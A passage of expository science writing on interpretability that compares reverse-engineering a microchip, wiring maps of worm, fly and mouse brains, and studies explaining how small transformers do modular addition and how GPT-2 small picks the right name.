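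Jonas and Kording argue that many of the differences between a chip and a brain should make the chip easier to study. The chip does exactly the same thing every time, and it has one kind of transistor, whereas the brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. They see little reason to expect their methods to work better on the brain.

Backup circuits support their argument, at least where lesions are concerned. If either of two circuits can do a job alone, removing one changes nothing, so single lesions make both look useless. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested single lesions on a small network that they had evolved to play Space Invaders. Cutting one neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, yet removing that whole neuron, connection included, did almost nothing. They then lesioned the neurons in many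 different combinations and averaged the difference that each one made. By this measure the same neuron was the most important in the network. (In the example of the two circuits, each would get half the credit.)

Sejnowski's point about rewiring is harder to answer. The 6502 can run different programs without changing, but an animal's brain changes when it learns a skill. Part of a brain could therefore be specialised for one behaviour, and a lesion might correctly reveal it. The same is true of artificial networks, because training stores their skills in the weights. A network that has learned to play Donkey Kong could contain a neuron specialised for that game, so the chip study does not settle how well ablation works on language models.

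Jonas and Kording also left out some of neuroscience's methods, as Medical Xpress (2017) acknowledged. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests stimulation. A researcher could set the voltages on one transistor and watch its output, then do the same with a few transistors to identify the gates, then with an adder, and so on up to the whole chip. This seems likely to work on a processor if the researcher can tell where each module begins and ends. Benster doubts that it would carry over easily to brains, since nobody knows whether they have such modules.

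Another weakness is that none of the analyses tested a hypothesis about what the chip was computing. Jonas and Kording largely agree, and write that they could have searched for an adder if they had known processors contain them. They are less confident that guessing will work for brains, because there are so many possible models to test. If the brain is simple, somebody may eventually guess the right model, but otherwise the search may never end.

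### Trying again

Kording returned to the same chip a few years later with Xinyue Wang in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022). They first found which transistors affect which others by disturbing them one at a time and watching for changes within half a clock tick. They could not get this from the wiring diagram, because it does not show which end of a connection is the cause. The effects also varied over time. Disturbing transistor 452 changed many others at one moment, but few or none at two earlier moments.

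They then trained a transformer to recognise causes from recordings alone, using half of the chip's transistors, and tested it on the other half. The task is hard because few pairs of transistors are causally linked: about 300 of 36,000 in one stretch of recording. They measured performance by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged pairs that are genuine. The transformer scored 0.48 on Donkey Kong, against 0.13 for both correlation and Granger causality, and did about as well on the other two games without further training. This was a large improvement, but even a perfect method would only have identified which transistors affect which, and somebody would still have had to notice that some of them form an adder.

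The original study also led two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University to define what it would mean to succeed at reverse engineering a system. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, require a summary that a person or program can use to find the smallest set of changes that would produce some desired new behaviour. The summary must be too short to contain a simulation of the whole system. The list of 186 transistors fails this test because it shows how to break a game but not how to make the chip subtract where it used to add. Gurushankar and Grover also proved, under certain assumptions, that no single procedure can pass the test for every possible system. Their proof does not rule out passing it for a particular system, and they did so for several toy systems.

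Engineers who knew what to look for got further with a different processor, the Texas Instruments MSP430. In *Solver Aided Reverse Engineering of Architectural Features*, Zorn, Grossman and Ceze assumed from the start that each arithmetic instruction could be written as a short program of operations on bits, and had software fill in the details. The software proposed a program that fitted a few hundred measurements, and the researchers checked it against the real chip on every possible input, of which there are only about a million for the eight-bit instructions. If the program got one wrong, they added that case to the measurements and tried again. Checking every input gave them assurance that the finished programs correctly describe what the chip computes, though the programs don't describe the circuits that compute it.

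The same approach was less successful with the chip's timing. Half a page of the manual lists how many clock cycles each instruction takes, and the list was mostly right for single instructions. But one pair of instructions that should have taken six cycles took seven. A model that predicted every measured pair correctly needed tables with thousands of entries, and it still failed on some sequences of three. Zorn and colleagues thought this model was probably less useful to a programmer than the half page, because it "lacks explicable structure". So even for a simple processor, and with the right kind of knowledge, an accurate description was sometimes too long to help someone understand the chip.

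All this work on the 6502 depended on access, since the chip could not have been simulated without its full wiring diagram. But complete access did not give Jonas and Kording an explanation, even of a small chip that engineers already understood. They looked for rhythms, the stimuli that each part responded to most, and the parts responsible for each behaviour, but the chip was organised into gates, registers and an instruction cycle. Engineers know to look for these because other engineers designed them. Nobody designed the inside of a trained network or an animal's brain, so researchers have to discover how it is organised as well as how it works.

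## Worm, fly and mouse brains whose wiring has been mapped

For a few small animals, biologists now have something like the wiring diagram that Jonas and Kording had for the 6502. The oldest is of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published it in 1986, after cutting worms into thin slices, photographing the slices through an electron microscope and tracing each cell from one slice to the next.

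The map has helped researchers work out how the worm turns some sensations into movements. They can also name cells that take part in particular actions, such as AVA and AVE in crawling backwards. But nobody can yet calculate from the map what the worm will do next. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, published forty years after the map, still describes as central the question of how the wiring supports the worm's range of behaviour.

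### Testing the worm's map

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues checked the worm's wiring map against real signals. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds, they activated a single neuron and watched the other neurons in the head. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head. In 6% of the tested pairs, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

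Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment using only the anatomy. They based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses between the two neurons, and used gene activity as an indication of whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly in real worms, but over all pairs the predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. The researchers next used a computer to find the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor, so the unknown strengths were probably not the only problem.

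Part of the explanation is that some signals don't travel along the wiring. Neurons can release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the researchers activated it. Three types of neuron that responded strongly to RID in ordinary worms responded weakly or not at all in mutants that cannot release these molecules normally. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, and some of these signals took less than a second.

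The experiment also has weaknesses. The worms were immobilised, and the engineered strain is sluggish even when free to move. Responses to the same stimulation could vary from trial to trial, sometimes even reversing sign. Drifting molecules may matter less in larger brains, where they have further to travel. Still, the mismatch does not depend on the details of the simulation, because many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no sign of a working connection.

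### Two simulations of the fly's brain

In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published a map of the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons. Software traced the cells through the microscope images, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a very simple simulation in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Every neuron follows the same rule. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and each spike from another neuron raises or lowers it. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets; otherwise it drifts back to rest. A connection with ten synapses changes the voltage ten times as much as a connection with one, and whether the voltage rises or falls depends on the transmitter that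 the sending neuron appears to use. The researchers took nearly all the other values from earlier work and adjusted only one, the strength per synapse.

Activating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fire in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with the connection strengths shuffled. Researchers then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The flies lifted their proboscis in response to 10 of the 11 types that the simulation had predicted would cause this, and to 4 of the 95 that it had predicted would not.

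The simulation was right about 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could test. That figure slightly overstates how well it did, because most neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis. Predicting "no movement" for all 106 neuron types would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. Without the tests of these 106 types, the simulation's accuracy was 84%. Some of its correct predictions were far from obvious. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The simulation predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong enough, and experiments confirmed both the suppression and the exception.

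One of the errors involved a type of neuron called Phantom. Activating it makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but nothing happened in the simulation. According to the map, Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third, which helps drive the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by stopping the second neuron from inhibiting the third. Simulated neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so the second neuron wasn't inhibiting the third to begin with.

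In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) found the missing values by training a model, as engineers do with artificial networks. They modelled 45,669 neurons in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They gave neurons of the same type the same properties, which left only 734 unknown values. They then trained the model to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings from a fly, and repeated this 50 times from different starting points.

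Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types in the model respond more to light or to dark, and the models' combined prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified the two best-known families of motion detectors. Models with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted responses to light and dark well, but they did poorly on the direction of motion, which required training to predict.

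Knowing both the wiring and the task was not enough to determine how the circuit works. In real flies, cells called T4c respond to upward motion. In some of the trained models they responded to upward motion, in others to downward motion, and in a third group to neither. The "upward" models had an average error of 5.297 on the task and the "downward" ones 5.316, a difference of less than half a percent. The two groups had identical wiring but used different mechanisms, with the light and dark preferences of two types of cell that feed into T4c swapped between the groups. A researcher who records from T4c in a living fly can rule out the wrong models and so also learn about those two cell types.

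### Giving the map a body

Two maps published in 2026 cover both the fly's brain and its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. Harvard, Princeton and their partners published the first, of a female fly, in June, according to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’*. They found that local circuits near the relevant body parts, rather than a central hub in the brain, control many behaviours. The second, published in September, covers more than 166,000 neurons in a male, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. One of the researchers called the map's diagram of the taste system a "hypothesis-generation tool", meaning that it shows biologists where to start looking.

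When a map includes the nerve cord, researchers can follow a signal from a sense organ to the neurons that move the legs, and connect the map to a virtual body. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, did this with the female map, using Shiu and colleagues' settings and no training. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in arenas with walls. It reached 18% when the researchers rewired the connections at random but kept the number for each neuron the same, and 2% when they replayed the intact fly's leg commands with its senses switched off. The fly therefore needed both its particular wiring and feedback from its senses.

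This is impressive for a simulation that nobody had trained, but the researchers wrote the rules that turn motor-neuron activity into steps and turns. Those rules made the simulated fly turn away from the side with stronger activity, whereas a real fly turns towards it. Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways with known functions against success criteria they had written in advance, and seven passed outright. The last step of the escape reflex, in which a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers a jump, did not. In a living fly, this neuron passes its signal on largely through a direct electrical junction, which the map does not include. When the researchers added the junction by hand, the step worked.

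In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues showed that lifelike movement is weak evidence that a simulated brain is accurate. They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The virtual fly walked much like a real one, although worms have no legs. The researchers call the result "biologically meaningless" because the trained network could compensate for errors in the rest of the model.

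The same caution applies to several projects that attracted attention in 2026. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon Systems had attached Shiu and colleagues' simulation to a virtual body and planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The company had released code for the brain, but not for its connection to the body. In September, hobbyists posted videos of the male map playing video games. Mineault checked the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. One played Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, but its creator had trained it on a single track and it made little use of its visual input.

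A stricter test is to compare the simulation's internal activity with a real animal's. At a conference in November 2026, a team from the Janelia research campus in Virginia presented a virtual fly in which the map controls 96 leg muscles. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that when this fly turned, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord were active in a pattern similar to that in living flies.

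### A cubic millimetre of mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and nobody has mapped its whole brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest attempt so far, the MICrONS project. The team showed videos to a mouse while recording from its visual cortex, then sliced and imaged the same cubic millimetre of tissue. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports that they recorded responses from more than 70,000 neurons and that the reconstruction contains about 500 million synapses. Because both kinds of data came from one animal, researchers can look up what many of the neurons respond to as well as what they connect to.

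Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the data to show that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect, even when they are in different areas or layers. This rule describes a great many synapses briefly, as a good explanation should, but it doesn't explain what the circuit computes. Members of the same team also trained an artificial network on the recordings, and it could predict how the mouse's neurons would respond to kinds of images it had not been trained on. Researchers can run unlimited experiments on this copy of part of the mouse's visual system, but the copy is itself a trained network that would need to be explained.

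### What a wiring map leaves out

All of these projects had to cope with missing information, starting with the strength of each connection. Researchers usually assume that strength is proportional to the number of synapses, which can be badly wrong. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation, a smell activated 68% of the cells in a layer that the fly uses to learn about odours, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies. The researchers had to cut one class of synapse to 15% of its assumed strength to get a realistic figure. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others can also be uncertain. Software predicts each neuron's transmitter from the images, and it got the transmitter wrong for a large neuron that normally inhibits this layer, so the simulated neuron excited the layer instead. Some mammalian neurons release more than one transmitter, so correctly identifying one would not be enough to determine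 the neuron's effect.

A map also leaves out most chemical modulation. Besides the neuropeptides that Randi and colleagues detected, chemicals such as dopamine can strengthen some connections and weaken others, so the same wiring can work as different circuits when an animal is hungry or frightened. Because a map records a dead animal's wiring at one moment, it does not show activity that was already under way, such as the brake that Phantom releases, or how the connections changed as the animal learned.

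The file of a trained artificial network has none of these gaps, which supports Olah's claim that full access is a real advantage. Lappalainen and colleagues tested how much connection strengths matter by hiding information about artificial networks and trying to recover the activity of their neurons. When they knew only which neurons were connected, the correlation between recovered and true activity was 0.85 for networks with 10% of the possible connections, but 0.38 for networks with 80%. When they also had a noisy estimate of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 for both.

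### How complicated is one neuron?

Most of these simulations treat a neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs, but neurons in the mammalian cortex may do much more. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London tested how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one. They trained networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron, to the nearest millisecond from its thousands of inputs. This took a network with seven layers, while a single artificial unit was enough to imitate the kind of simple neuron in Shiu and colleagues' simulation. *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the researchers' own centre in Jerusalem, puts the network needed for one cortical neuron at around 600 to 900 units.

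Most of the extra depth came from NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from their model neuron, a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) was enough to imitate it. NMDA receptors respond strongly only if the membrane around them is already excited, so several inputs that arrive together on the same branch have a much larger effect than the same inputs scattered over the cell. This lets each branch act partly on its own. The review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that one type of human neuron could support about 25 such local events at once, compared with 14 in the rat.

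The review also describes a branch that responds to either of two inputs but not to both together. No perceptron like the one in the cheese-festival example can do this, whatever its weights. Its threshold cannot be below zero, because it must stay off when neither input is on. To respond to either input alone, it needs each weight to be above the threshold. The sum of the two weights is then also above the threshold, so the perceptron responds to both inputs together.

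This makes the comparison between neurons and artificial units even looser than the one between synapses and parameters, but it does not show that a brain is 600 times harder to explain. As Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) notes, the neuron that the networks imitated was a simulation, and nobody yet knows how much of this capacity brains use. An explanation may also need much less detail than an exact imitation. Shiu and colleagues ignored the shape of every neuron and still made mostly correct predictions about feeding, although flies' neurons differ from those in the human cortex.

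### Reading speech and pictures from brain activity

Researchers have had far more success at reading information out of human brains than at explaining them. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), Nicholas Card and colleagues worked with a 45-year-old man who could no longer speak clearly because of motor neurone disease. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in a part of his cortex that controls speech. As he tried to say sentences shown on a screen, an artificial network learned to match patterns of brain activity to speech sounds, and language models turned the likely sounds into words. On the second day of use, the system got 90.2% of words right with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. With more training it reached 97.5%, and it stayed that accurate for more than eight months after the surgery.

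Researchers can also use brain scans, which need no surgery, to identify the picture a person is looking at. In *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (2023), Paul Scotti and colleagues used scans of people who had each spent many hours in a scanner looking at thousands of photographs. Given a new scan, their system could pick the photograph the person was looking at from 300 candidates more than 90% of the time. The scanner measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each containing many thousands of neurons, so the researchers had far less detailed access to the brain than Randi and colleagues had to the worm's.

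Both systems worked without anyone knowing how the cortex produces speech or recognises a photograph. They needed only brain activity that varied reliably with the words or pictures, and a network that could learn the relationship from examples. The Transmitter's *Trading places* illustrates the difference between predicting an outcome and knowing its cause with L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease. A program might use the drug's side effects, such as headaches, to predict how much a patient will improve, but the headaches do not cause the improvement, and treating them would not undo it.

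Decoders are also reliable only under conditions like those they were trained in. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Jerry Tang and colleagues recovered the gist of stories from brain scans of people listening to them. The listeners could prevent this by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

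## A small transformer whose method of addition was worked out

The network that researchers have come closest to explaining completely is a small transformer that does sums. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112, then subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. So 50 + 40 is 90, but 100 + 30 is 17. (The cash register that showed 2 for 100 + 30 was adding modulo 128.)

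The transformer has a single layer, with four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 parameters. It receives the numbers as 113 unrelated tokens, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, so it had only memorised answers. They kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

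### Adding numbers as angles

The network had learned to place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Each number corresponds to an angle, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. Going past a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113.

Rather than storing an angle directly, the network stores the cosine and sine of the angle, which give the point's position on the circle. If A and B are the angles of the two numbers, two identities from school trigonometry give the position of their sum:

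cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The network then gives every possible answer a score. For an answer with angle C, the score is

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C.

The score is 1 if C equals A + B or differs from it by a whole number of full turns, and lower otherwise. The model outputs the answer with the highest score.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With seven numbers on the circle, each step is about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257° and 4 is at 206°. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the second gives 0.87 + 0.10 = 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 103°, which is two steps round the circle. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 are fairly close, at 0.62.

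More circles make the winner clearer. On a second circle, each number is two steps from the next, and on a third circle, three steps. An answer that is close to the correct one on one circle may be far from it on another:

| Possible answer | First circle | Second circle | Third circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
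| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Extra circles matter much more with 113 numbers, because the neighbours of the correct answer score 0.998 on the simplest circle. The network used five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart. These step sizes are called frequencies. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

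### Evidence from the weights and from training

Nanda and colleagues came to the idea of circles after noticing that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They then used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, on the weights that represent the numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any real extent, and the later parts of the network used five of them.

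The formula also matched how the network used the waves. The sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each followed a simple formula involving a single frequency, and replacing these neurons with their formulas did not change the accuracy.

Ablation was the strongest test. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the network's error, or loss. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the outputs was slightly harmful. The researchers had a formula that predicted which removals would do damage, whereas the lesions on the microchip identified transistors that a game needed but not what they did.

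They used the same idea to look back at training. At each stage they measured how well the network did with only the five final frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. The network did not use the frequencies during the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, although its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. That performance improved suddenly afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. Weight decay caused this. It is a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking all the weights, which favours solutions that need less weight. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked.

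So an ability that seemed to appear suddenly had been developing gradually for thousands of passes. But the researchers could measure this progress only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network used, and they could not predict when the jump would come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since explained where the frequencies come from. In a simpler network, the researchers found that each neuron starts with all the frequencies, which then compete during training. They proved for an idealised version that the neuron's random starting weights determine which frequency dominates, because one with a small head start grows much faster than the others.

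### The Clock and the Pizza

Later the same year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that similar networks can add in a different way. Nanda and colleagues' method, which the paper calls the Clock, has to multiply the cosines and sines of the two numbers together, and attention heads can help with this. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally, the network still learned to add, by a method they named the Pizza.

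The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 and the midpoint of 1 and 5 both lie in the direction of 3. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies in the direction of 9, on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, so the line identifies the answer. Doubling either direction gives that answer, because twice 3 is 6 and twice 9 is 18, which is also 6 modulo 12.

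This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, like 12 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. A network that uses the Pizza should therefore be less confident when the numbers are nearly opposite, and the network with fixed attention was. When the researchers left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for pairs a certain distance apart. With three circles it got 91.4%, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

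Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks while varying how much the attention could adapt. The Clock was more common with adaptable attention, and the Pizza with fixed attention or in wider networks. Many networks appeared to use neither. Among networks that learned the task, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future work.

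Two papers from a group based mainly at McGill University dispute how different the Clock and the Pizza are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded Zhong and colleagues' networks and looked at all the neurons of one frequency together. In the supposed Clock network, these neurons represented the inputs as a filled disc of midpoints, as in the Pizza network. The group found the same in hundreds of networks they trained themselves, and concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

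McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already argued that both methods are versions of one more general method. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In a network, each circle narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on that circle, and the correct answer is the one number that appears in every set. The researchers could not explain why some network designs learn a handful of frequencies and others learn all of them.

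The results in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) are compatible with the McGill group's view, although they look like evidence for the Clock. The paper's networks, which add modulo 31, all scored at least 0.976 on a measure for which Zhong and colleagues reported 0.85 for a Clock network and 0.17 for a Pizza network. But this measure depends only on a network's outputs, while the McGill group's view concerns the steps between input and output. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that Pizza networks can produce Clock-like outputs because they use additional circles to make up for the weakness with opposite numbers.

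Researchers disagree about how to describe the middle of the calculation, but they all accept that these networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies and add up the resulting scores. Finding the waves can depend on how the numbers are ordered. One group reported that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the pattern appears when the numbers are reordered by their logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

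### Addition in full-size language models

Large language models also use waves to add, although nobody trained them specifically for it. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found such waves inside these models and showed that the models' predictions depend on the waves. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) came to a similar conclusion.

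The details differ in a larger model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, works out times, days and months. Asked which month is six months after August, the model uses waves to add 8 and 6 in ordinary decimal arithmetic, then converts 14 into February, rather than adding directly on a circle of 12. It uses the same mechanism for hours and days of the week, and the researchers traced part of it to just 28 neurons. The small network's method helped them know what to look for, but they could not have assumed that the large model would use the same steps.

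### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Ablations show that an explanation is roughly right, but not how much it leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test, using the explanation to prove that the network is accurate. As with the cash register, trying every input would prove this without any understanding, but it takes a great deal of computation. Researchers who understand the network should be able to prove nearly the same thing with much less.

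They tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no neurons, and works in a simple way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. On average, the networks are right 99.92% of the time.

Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues' second proof uses the network's structure to show that it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. That check took about 34 million operations and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs that relied on the whole explanation needed only about 2 million operations, but the best of them guaranteed just 70.2%, and some guaranteed almost nothing.

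The guarantees weakened because the explanation is only approximately true. The head's attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number, but small irregularities remain, and a proof that ignores their details has to assume the worst case. If there were 100 leftover effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their total would usually be within 20 of zero, but without more information a proof would have to allow for a total as far as 100 from zero. The problem gets worse when errors pass from one part of a network to another. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel out in practice. If they are right, a person could understand everything meaningful about a network and still be unable to prove much about it.

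Yip and colleagues applied the test to modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had described the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that in Pizza networks, each neuron in effect calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together, the rectangles approximate the whole area under the curve, which is proportional to the cosine score. This let them prove limits on the layer's error without trying every pair of numbers.

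Researchers cannot yet produce such proofs for larger models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to build them automatically, using features that a second network has learned to identify. Its authors tried the method on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful limits for individual layers of neurons, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has the more modest aim of guaranteeing that a mechanism found on one input also works on slightly altered versions of it.

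### Many explanations for one tiny network

A good explanation might also have rivals that pass the same tests. To find out how many, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, and its output should be on if exactly one of its two inputs is on. (A single perceptron cannot do this, for the reason given in the previous section.)

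They first looked for circuits that could do the whole task alone, and found 85. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates like those in the microchip. This gave 45,543 interpretations consistent with the circuits' activations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. When they instead started from two possible algorithms and looked for matching places in the network, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they differ on what the network calculates or where.

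When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one. Training a network on several tasks at once did reduce the number, so language models may have fewer competing interpretations, since they use the same neurons for many tasks.

Such a simple task probably exaggerates the problem. With only two inputs, each on or off, a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. An explanation of modulo-113 addition has to fit thousands of sums, so a wrong one is more likely to fail. Méloux and colleagues also point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts what the network does and shows how to change it.

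Three 2026 papers found the same problem in other networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* describes 30 networks trained to tell whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest circuit that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen, and four units in one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found multiple circuits for the same task in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative circuits are common when a language model's confidence in its answer is low, and less common when it is high.

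Researchers disagree about whether the differences matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that the different circuits do the same thing, so finding one of them may be enough. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by different but equally defensible methods and found that they were not interchangeable. If so, a safety inspector's conclusions about a model could depend on which method the inspector used.

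Nanda and colleagues' network fully passes the test of access. It nearly passes the test of explanation, since a few lines of trigonometry predict most of what it does, though not exactly how its neurons do it. It also passes the test of assurance, because a computer can check all 12,769 sums in moments without using that explanation. Gross and colleagues could also check every input to their networks, but when they relied on their explanation instead, the accuracy they could guarantee fell from 99.9% to about 70%.

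## How GPT-2 picks the right name, and why finding circuits is hard

The networks in the previous section each learned one artificial task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the University of California, Berkeley, studied an ordinary language model, GPT-2 small (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They tried to explain how it finishes one kind of English sentence, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary".

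GPT-2 small, a modest model even then, has 117 million parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 24,000 times as many. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all. Wang and colleagues made test sentences by filling in 15 templates with names, places and objects. In 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The right name scored 3.56 higher on average, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

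### From the repeated name to the answer

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and saying the one left. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small does much the same, using 26 of its attention heads.

At the second "John", three heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. Six more heads produce the same signal in two steps. Two of them record at "went", the word after the first "John", that the previous word was "John". When "John" comes up again, the other four match it to that record. Researchers already knew that this two-step arrangement helps the model predict "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text, but they had not expected it to help rule out a name.

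At the final word, "to", four more heads copy the signal from the second "John". This signal makes a group of three heads, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers attend to names earlier in the sentence and copy them to the output. They now attend mostly to "Mary", which raises that name's score.

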